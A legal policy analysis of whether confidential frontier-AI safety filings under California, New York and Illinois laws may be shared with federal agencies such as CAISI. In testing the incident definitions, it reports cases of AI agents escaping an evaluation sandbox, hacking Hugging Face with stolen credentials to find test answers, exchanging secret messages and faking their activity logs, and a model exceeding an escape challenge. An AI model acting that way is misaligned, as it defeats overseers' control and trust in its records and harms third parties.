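# Sharing confidential frontier AI safety information between federal and state authorities

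## Who holds confidential AI safety information, and why they would share it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now give confidential safety information to both state and federal governments in the United States. States get written reports and risk summaries because state law requires companies to file them. Federal agencies get the models themselves to test, mostly because companies have agreed to provide them. Each level of government therefore has something the other lacks. Whether either may share what it has with the other depends on statutes, contracts and public-records law, much of which is less than two years old or still in draft.

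California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds to define which AI models and companies their laws cover. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, set these thresholds, and the other two states adopted them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to, and a large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but it lets a company work out before training starts whether the law will cover it. California's Department of Technology has to consider that kind of predictability when it reviews the definitions each year.

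Legislators were concerned about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's control.

### What companies hand over

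Much of what frontier developers write about safety is public. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new model. The confidential material either underlies these publications or is separate from them.

States learn from incident reports that something has gone seriously wrong with a model, or that a model has deceived its developer in a dangerous way. These reports can contain very little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally.

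The internal-use risk summary matters because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. In the summary, a large developer reports, normally every three months, on its assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The state receives only the summary, so officials see the company's conclusions without the evidence for them.

Employee reports come from staff who believe that their employer is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, and they may contradict the company's own filings. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Keeping these reports confidential protects the employee as well as trade secrets, and a careless transfer could reveal who made the report.

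Illinois will add audit reports. It is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois rules also cover publication of the audit report, so the sensitive part is likely to be the material the auditor saw while preparing it.

The most hazardous information the federal government holds is probably test results on unreleased models. Developers frequently give federal evaluators versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the results describe what the model can do without its full safeguards.

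Companies also hold security details, especially about how they guard their model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights has effectively copied the model. A California developer may redact such details from the documents it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years. The full text therefore stays with the company unless an incident, an audit or an investigation leads to its disclosure.

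### The agencies that receive it

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. It posts information about the law on the page for its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, next to an entry on the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which states already use to exchange warnings about cyber threats. The state Attorney General receives employee reports and can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law.

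In New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can also write regulations, including ones that require further reports, so it may come to hold more information. New York's Attorney General enforces the RAISE Act with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

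Illinois gave the job to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single body that will consult the state's attorney general. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The main federal holder of confidential AI safety information is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Evaluators from agencies across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency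 group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, have no frontier AI reporting statute of their own. They may still receive information from employees, because California's whistleblower protection covers disclosures to a federal authority.

### Binding reports, borrowed access

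The states can require a company to report to them, but they have little means of checking the reports. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to set up reporting channels, review incident reports and publish a yearly summary of them, none of which involves running a model.

Even a binding law can miss serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI itself said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards," as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the rogue AI incidents in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California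 agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a revival of parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order may improve California's capacity, but requiring plans falls short of setting up a testing laboratory.

CAISI, by contrast, can examine a model in depth, in a classified setting if necessary, but only if the developer submits it. The White House briefly considered a form of mandatory review, but President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

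### The case for sharing, and the case against

Suppose a developer tells California that one of its models has been deceiving the company's own monitoring systems. The Office of Emergency Services would receive a short statement about a technical failure it cannot reproduce. CAISI may have the same model in its laboratory, along with rival companies' models, and could find out whether the behavior is specific to one model or common to several. The legislature said it required incident reports so that government could "monitor, assess, and respond", but the people able to assess a problem like this one work mostly in Washington.

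A state official still has a reason to hesitate, because the federal government has spent the past year trying to get rid of laws like the one that produced the report. In a February 2026 letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to that state's frontier AI bill. The bill then died in the state senate. The Justice Department also has a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. An official in Sacramento could reasonably worry, though this is speculative, that a filing sent to one federal agency for technical help might reach another that wants to use it in a lawsuit.

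The federal government may also hold information that a state would want. For example, a developer's quarterly summary might describe the catastrophic risk from its internal models as low, while CAISI's tests of the same models suggest otherwise. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. California would clearly want the test results, and without them it might never know there was anything to ask about.

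But the same example shows why a developer would object. CAISI's access depends on the developer's consent, and a company that expects a state to use its test results in a penalty case can submit fewer models or leave their safeguards switched on. This objection is harder to answer than the state official's. A state that decides not to send a report to Washington still has the report, but if CAISI loses a developer's cooperation, no statute restores its access, and neither level of government learns what the model can do. Any arrangement for sharing test results with states therefore has to address what the states may use them for, as well as who may read them.

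### Permission, duty and protection

Arguments about sharing often go astray because people run together rules that do different jobs.

California and New York allow state agencies to share AI safety reports with other government bodies but leave the decision to the agencies. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" incident reports and employee reports to the federal government, among others. That clause gives federal officials no right to receive a report they ask for. New York's law similarly lets its new office share filings with other government agencies at its discretion.

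A legal duty to share information leaves its holder no choice. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require the Office to send individual incident reports to the federal government.

Protection from public disclosure lets a state refuse public-records requests from journalists, competitors and other members of the public. California's incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and employee reports have this protection because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

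None of these rules implies the others. The exemption from public disclosure does not require an incident report to stay within state government, so the Office of Emergency Services can refuse a newspaper's request for the report and still send it to CAISI. The office can also withhold the report from both, since "may transmit" permits sharing but does not require it. Nor does the state exemption settle whether a federal agency must release its copy, because that agency answers records requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act.

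### Federal preemption in December 2026

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A state that loses its reporting law this way also loses the filings it might have shared. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), so the state laws stand.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other means the administration has used against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed by Trump on 11 December 2025, created the Justice Department task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which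 a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the matter by the end of November. Colorado, sued by xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its act before a judge ruled.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and the heads of six technology companies, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The testing framework in the June order is also voluntary. Neither the accord nor the framework relieves a developer of a filing that state law requires.

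Congress could substantially change the position, and the leading bill has been moving closer to the states' position. A House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Its successor on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Under the bill, states could place no new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

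On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported at the start of December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which improves the revised bill's chances of passing. Neither majority could override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

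The choice between the two versions also affects who holds the information. Under the July bill, incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. If federal law set a floor instead, a developer might have to report the same incident to the federal government and several states, and officials in each would hold their own version of it.

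## Which events and documents produce a confidential filing

A developer that has a serious incident in January 2027 may have to report it to three states. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, but they set different deadlines and name different recipients. An official who wants information from another government therefore first needs to know whether any law required a filing, and which office would have it by now. Sometimes there will be no record to share, because the definitions leave out many events that most people would call AI safety incidents.

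The table compares the three state laws with the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026. The state columns follow the text of the statutes: SB 53 as the California Legislature passed it; the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), with definitions from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted). The federal column follows *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group.

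| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Federal discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not law |
| What counts as an incident | Unauthorized access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | No actual death, injury or property loss needed; deception of the developer left out |
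| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 15 days after discovery |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours |
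| Who gets the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | CAISI |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short and plain statement, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons and short statement; the state's reporting form also covers internal use | Goes through a confidential reporting channel |

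The FRONTIER Act has since replaced the draft and is still changing. The federal column shows where Congress might depart from the states, but it is not a sound basis for a compliance plan.

### What has to happen before a report is due

Most of the state definition requires actual harm. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to file an incident report for the theft alone. Loss of control also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The statutes do not define "loss of control" or set a minimum for the injury, so a minor injury to one person would be enough.

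Developers must also report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition of that risk sets thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, so the phrase most naturally means that an event of that size has occurred. A state could argue that smaller harm from the same kind of danger is enough. The wording doesn't quite rule this out, but that reading would make the thresholds nearly pointless. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

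Only the deception provision can cover a near miss. It requires a developer to report when a frontier model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Deceiving someone else, such as a customer, does not count. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes set no threshold for a material increase, so the developer makes the first judgment.

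The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as a "critical safety incident" and that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. For example, a developer might learn that its model has helped someone build a weapon and that the person is about to use it. If nobody has been harmed yet and the model has not deceived the developer, the rule as written does not apply.

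New York's original definition was wider. The first version of the RAISE Act made an event reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". A later bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced that version with the present article, so older summaries of the Act may describe a reporting duty that is no longer in the law.

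The federal draft and the state laws each cover some events that the other does not. A theft of model weights that injured nobody might be reportable to CAISI but not to any state. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring, the developer might have to tell the states but not CAISI.

### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face intrusion

California officials have already publicly applied the definition to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their closed test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the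 test answers.

Neither KQED nor the San Francisco news site Mission Local describes any injury, or damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but loss of control without an injury is not enough to produce a filing, so the remaining possible ground is deception.

Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log deceives whoever monitors it, which supports the case for a report. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that a test that rewards breaking into computers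 also encourages a model to hide what it did, but the exclusion does not obviously cover such a test.

It is harder to say whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are among the ways a catastrophe can arise under the statute. But OpenAI had removed safeguards that its released models normally have, and a break-in at one company falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

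Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He said this about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their findings. By then, OpenAI staff had already told a security conference that the models worked together through message boards, as Fortune (2026) reported. The office has since held to its position, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address the faked logs, and whether the deception provision applies seems less clear-cut than the office's answer suggests.

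California probably has no incident report on the hack, though OpenAI may have told the state something informally. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED does not name those authorities, so its account does not establish whether OpenAI told CAISI, or when. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack. The investigation could produce far more documentation than the short statement SB 53 requires, but those documents would not be incident reports, and the rules for sharing them may differ.

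The same test applies to the June 2026 access to an Australian Medicare portal. The state definitions do not limit where the harm must occur, so it does not matter that the portal is foreign. Access to records would not be enough by itself to create a reporting duty. The access would also have to lead to injury or damage on the scale the statutes describe, or involve a model deceiving its own developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. An official should establish those facts before assuming that any state has a filing.

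An experiment with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model is closer to falling under the exclusion for evaluations. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it succeeded. It then went beyond the challenge and built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had set out to elicit the escape but may not have set out to elicit the additional steps. Those steps would be reportable only if they involved deceiving Anthropic and showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

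The amendment OpenAI requested in August would close part of this gap. It would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and have developers monitor them for conduct that could defeat another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Such a rule would fit the Hugging Face case well. It was unclear whether the legislature could act in the last days of its session, so anyone relying on the definition should check for a later amendment.

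New York and Illinois would face the same arguments if a similar hack happened in 2027, since they share California's definition. The federal draft might well have required a report, because its reporting requirement does not depend on actual harm. In that case, CAISI would have held a record that the states lacked.

### How far apart the reports can arrive

If a developer discovers and confirms an incident at the same moment, it must report to New York and Illinois within three days and to California within 15. New York can therefore hold a report for 12 days before California's is due.

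The gap between the Illinois and California deadlines can be longer than 12 days, because the deadlines do not all run from the same event. Suppose a developer has enough evidence on 1 March 2027 to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on 8 March. Illinois must have the report by 4 March. It is unclear under California's SB 53 whether "discovering" an incident means confirming it or first reasonably believing that it occurred. If it means confirming it, the California report is due on 23 March, 19 days after the Illinois deadline. If it means the first reasonable belief, the report is due on 16 March and the gap is 12 days.

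New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, and the statute does not specify that the earlier of the two applies. In the example, a developer might claim that it had until 11 March. That reading would let a company delay its report by putting off its determination, which the reasonable-belief wording is presumably meant to prevent. A cautious developer would file by 4 March.

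Companies and regulators could easily disagree about when a belief became reasonable. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If a law's reporting deadline runs from reasonable belief, a regulator would want to know what the company understood in May. California's 15-day deadline gives companies more time to investigate, but it also leaves the state without a report while it could still act on the incident.

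A developer can avoid the problem by filing under all three laws at the same time. The required contents are nearly the same, and all three laws let a developer amend its report as it learns more. But SB 53 does not require the developer to file early, and New York's office is allowed, but not required, to send its copy to California.

In an emergency, a city police department could have a record of an incident before the state office does, because the 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the incident, and the statutes mention law enforcement and public safety agencies. In California and New York, the ordinary reporting duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some doubt about whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report or is required in addition to it. For Illinois, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier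 AI* treats the two as separate duties. A developer would be wise to make both reports in all three states, because the agency that reviews incidents might otherwise never get a report of the most urgent ones.

### Filings that arrive without an incident

Internal-use risk summaries will probably make up the larger share of confidential material, because developers file them on a schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong. The usual schedule is every three months, but all three states allow another reasonable one. In California, the developer chooses the alternative and tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while New York and Illinois have to agree to it. An official in another government should therefore ask which schedule a company is on before expecting a new summary each quarter.

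The duty to file a summary applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not itself require the developer to carry out an assessment. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it assesses this risk. A developer that files no summary for a quarter may have ignored the law or may have had no new assessment to summarize.

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already runs an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also report incidents there, so a company attacked by someone else's model can notify the state. Officials must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

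An employee can make a report even when the company had nothing to file. California protects an employee who reports a danger they reasonably believe to be catastrophic, even if nobody has been harmed. The employee-protection chapter also has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which FindLaw reproduces. It covers foundation models generally, including those below the computing threshold for a frontier model, and it counts property damage after a theft of model weights. The broader definition does not expand the company's reporting duty. Because two California laws use the same term for different sets of events, an official asking for "critical safety incident" records should specify which definition is meant.

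Illinois will usually receive only redacted audit reports. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details under the statute. The Illinois public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes, so the legislature evidently expected the state to receive some, but no routine filing includes them.

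Illinois will at least know which companies should be filing. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers information including the developer's ownership and addresses. Morrison Foerster notes that the agency will publish a list of the developers that have filed one. The statement does not describe a model's risks, but the list gives officials elsewhere a starting point.

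Outsiders cannot easily tell how many filings exist. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. California's first yearly summary of incidents may help. New York's summaries begin in January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. None of these summaries will name companies, so an official who needs information about a particular company will still have to ask for it.

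### When a federal report takes the place of a state one

Each state law has an interoperability clause, which lets a developer meet a state reporting duty by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* suggests that these clauses could make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state laws. The clauses' main effect on information sharing is that a state could stop receiving incident reports.

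The process starts when a state designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. California's Office of Emergency Services may do this by regulation, according to the reporting section as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The document's incident reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. New York's office has the same power. Illinois's agency "shall designate" qualifying standards on its website, so it has less choice once one exists. But a federal standard must meet more conditions to qualify in Illinois, including independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

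The developer then declares to the state that it intends to use the designated standard. A developer that does not do so continues reporting to the state as before.

After the declaration, the law deems the developer to comply with the state requirement to the extent that the developer meets the federal one. Failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. A developer that chose to rely on designated federal guidance could therefore face state penalties for departing from it, even though federal guidance is often voluntary. To prove a violation, the state might need to know what the developer had told federal officials, who would have the evidence.

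The clauses differ in which duties they cover. New York's replaces only the duty to report incidents, so developers would still have to send summaries of risks from internal use. California's applies to the section on reporting incidents, and the duty to send summaries is in a separate section, which suggests that this duty would continue too. Illinois's clause refers to the whole act, and Morrison Foerster reads it as covering the framework and audit duties as well as incident reports. Whether a developer could also stop sending summaries to Illinois would depend on what the federal standard required in their place.

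New York requires a developer that reports under a designated federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. California and Illinois have no such requirement. California's clause provides that a federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to the state. California would know which developers had chosen to follow the federal standard, because they must declare it, but it might not hear about their incidents unless federal officials passed the reports on. Any incidents it didn't hear about would also be missing from its yearly summary, which covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed.

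The June federal draft illustrates the danger. Its 15-day deadline matches California's but is much longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois, so those two states would struggle to call it equivalent. California could object that the draft leaves out deception, but it would still have the easiest case for designating the federal standard, and it would have no right to a copy of the federal filings. The draft would probably have made designation irrelevant, because it also preempted state laws for three years. Under the floor preemption that Trahan proposed in November, a state could keep a stricter reporting law, and whether it designated the federal standard would matter.

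Under California's clause, the Office of Emergency Services "may" designate a federal standard, so without new legislation it could decline to designate any until it had a firm arrangement for receiving copies. Illinois has less room to decline if a federal standard meets all of the state's conditions.

In September 2026, Morrison Foerster described the designation of a federal standard as still to come in all three states. The Cal OES reporting page did not mention a designated standard either. A developer must report its incidents to California until the state designates a standard and the developer declares that it will use it.

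## When a state agency may pass a filing on

Before sending a company's filing to another government, a state official has to determine what kind of record it is, whether the recipient is allowed to have it, what risks to weigh, and which office makes the decision. Each of the three laws covers these points in a transmission clause, the provision listing which records an agency may pass to which authorities. The clauses are similar but can lead to different results for the same document. The table is based on the California text reproduced by Counsel Stack and the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

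| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Incident reports and covered-employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | Incident reports |
| Recipients | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, "appropriate State agencies" |
| Who decides | Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General or Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
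| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security | Must "strongly consider" | May consider | Must "strongly consider" |
| Duty to share | None | None, but must consider sending to the state Attorney General | None |
| Duty to notify the company | None | None | None |

The clause permits, but does not require, sharing California's incident reports with legislators and the governor. CalMatters (2025) overstated this when it reported that they "will be shared".

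The rest of the Illinois act doesn't require officials to notify the company either, and neither do the California and New York reporting sections. New York's office could add that requirement by regulation. The clauses don't stop an official from notifying the company voluntarily, which would let the company point out which details are sensitive. Notice would be a bad idea if the record came from an employee or concerned a company under investigation.

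### Which documents count as reports

A developer's incident report qualifies. A report from a member of the public probably does too, because each law sets up a single mechanism for developers and the public, and the clauses do not distinguish between them.

The clause is harder to apply when a developer reports an event as a precaution, unsure whether it meets the definition of a critical safety incident. It makes more sense to go by what the developer submitted than by what the state later concludes about the event. One could argue that a filing about an event that falls outside the definition was never a report of a critical safety incident, so the clause does not cover it. But under that reading, a state agency could not ask a federal laboratory for help in working out whether an event qualifies.

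The clauses do not mention officials' own notes, later correspondence with the developer, or Illinois's unredacted audit reports, and they do not cover evidence that a state gathers through enforcement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Internal documents the Attorney General obtains in that case would not become incident reports just because they describe an incident. He would need to check the rules on investigations and litigation before giving them to a federal agency.

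### Internal-use summaries in California and Illinois

Neither California's clause nor Illinois's mentions internal-use risk summaries, and the omission looks deliberate. The subdivision immediately after SB 53's transmission clause lists the summaries among three kinds of record exempt from public-records requests, so the legislature probably would have named them in the transmission clause too if it had meant to include them. Both laws also require officials to limit access to the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know", a rule that does not apply to incident reports.

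The timing makes the case stronger in Illinois. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The clause in that act does cover the summaries. Illinois legislators sent their bill to the governor three months later, so they could have copied New York's wording, but they used a narrower list.

However, neither clause forbids sending a summary. The words "may transmit" allow an agency to send one kind of record, which does not in itself ban it from sending another. An agency with a general power to cooperate with other governments might rely on that power to send a summary. The need-to-know rule may not prevent this either. A CAISI evaluator testing the same model arguably has a specific need to know what the developer concluded about it, and neither law expressly limits "personnel" to state employees.

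Reading the omission as a complete ban would also prevent the sharing of unlisted records with other California agencies, because the same clause covers that sharing. The Office of Emergency Services could not show a summary to the Attorney General, who might need it to prove that the developer had made a false statement in it. Illinois largely avoids this problem because its need-to-know rule applies to both the agency and the Attorney General, which implies that both may have access.

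That is a good reason to doubt a complete ban, but it does little to help a federal agency. CAISI, unlike the Attorney General, does not enforce the act under which the company filed the summary. Relying on a general power is also a problem because the duty to "strongly consider" risks comes with the transmission clause. An agency acting outside that clause might be able to send its most closely guarded record with less scrutiny than a short incident report, a result that neither legislature is likely to have wanted.

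The safer reading is that neither state has authorized its agencies to send these summaries to the federal government. An official who wants to send one should first identify a separate law that allows it. If a summary is alarming, the official can ask the developer to give CAISI a copy, or ask whether the developer also owes the state an incident report, which the state could send to the federal government.

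### Federal agencies and other states as recipients

California and Illinois let state officials send incident reports to "the federal government" without saying which part of it. The word "appropriate" applies only to state agencies. An incident report could therefore lawfully go to CAISI, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, or the Justice Department, whose task force is challenging state AI laws. The clauses also set no conditions on what the recipient does with the report. A state official worried about this can decline to send the report or insist on an agreement first.

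It is less clear whether California may send a report to New York, but "appropriate state agencies" seems to mean only California agencies. The phrase appears in a list with the Legislature and the Governor, both California's, and the list mentions the federal government separately. If the legislature had wanted to include the other 49 states, it would probably have said so. The case for a broader reading is that New York's Department of Financial Services is a state agency in the ordinary sense of the words, and that three states with nearly identical laws have good reason to share information.

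Illinois's wording more clearly supports the same reading. The act capitalizes "State" when it means Illinois, and its transmission clause refers to "appropriate State agencies". Elsewhere, the act requires each large developer to name a contact for inquiries from the agency "or other governmental entities", a broader phrase that the drafters evidently could have used in the transmission clause but did not.

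New York used the broader phrase "governmental entities", so its office may send reports to California, Illinois or a city police department. The reporting section does not limit the phrase to American entities, so a foreign government's AI safety institute might also qualify. But none of the three transmission clauses lists private recipients, so a state that wanted help from a nonprofit evaluator such as METR could not rely on its clause to share a report.

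New York may therefore send reports to California and Illinois, but they probably may not send theirs to New York. This will not matter much when a developer has filed the same report with all three states. It matters more when New York receives a report days before California does, or when a developer has described the same event differently to different states. If the descriptions differ, New York could send its version to California, but California would have trouble showing New York the discrepancy. California could ask the developer for permission to share its report or to correct its New York filing.

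### Weighing the risks, and who decides

In California and Illinois, the duty to "strongly consider" risks requires an official to think seriously about them before sending a report, but it does not bar sending one that contains trade secrets. Some of the listed risks can also favor sharing. Public safety and national security are both on the list, and withholding a report about a model its developer cannot control may endanger the public more than sending it would.

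Neither law sets out a procedure for this. A short written note would be enough to show that the official had done it. In the note, the official should identify what is sensitive in the report, explain why the recipient needs it, and consider whether a redacted copy would suffice. CalMatters expected legislators' copies to have trade secrets removed, and the clause does not prevent the state from removing them from a federal agency's copy too.

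New York's clause, by contrast, puts more emphasis on reasons to share. It suggests that the office consider how severe the incident is, whether the risk continues, any legal obligations, the need to coordinate with others, and the availability of information. Most of these favor sharing, while the risks to trade secrets and security are factors the office "may consider, at its discretion." As written, the clause would let the office send a report full of security details without considering what would happen if they leaked. That would be careless, but the clause itself would give a company little basis to object.

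Under New York's wording, the office may transmit records to other governmental entities "at their discretion", which could grammatically mean the recipients' discretion. An expert commentary published by IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, changes the phrase to "at its discretion", giving the choice to the office. That reading must be right, because the suggested factors are for the office to weigh before it sends anything, and they would make little sense if a recipient could demand the record.

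In California, SB 53 lets either the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services transmit reports. An earlier version had the Attorney General publish a yearly summary of both incident and employee reports, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law gave incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither office needs the other's agreement to transmit a report, so a federal agency that one has turned down can ask the other, if it also holds the report. The two offices should agree in advance on which will answer federal requests.

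The same problem is worse in Illinois, because developers must send their incident reports to both the agency and the Attorney General. Either may transmit a report, but the act requires the Attorney General "and" the agency to consider the risks. This may mean only that each must do so when it sends a report. It could also mean that both must do so before either sends one. A joint review would satisfy both readings.

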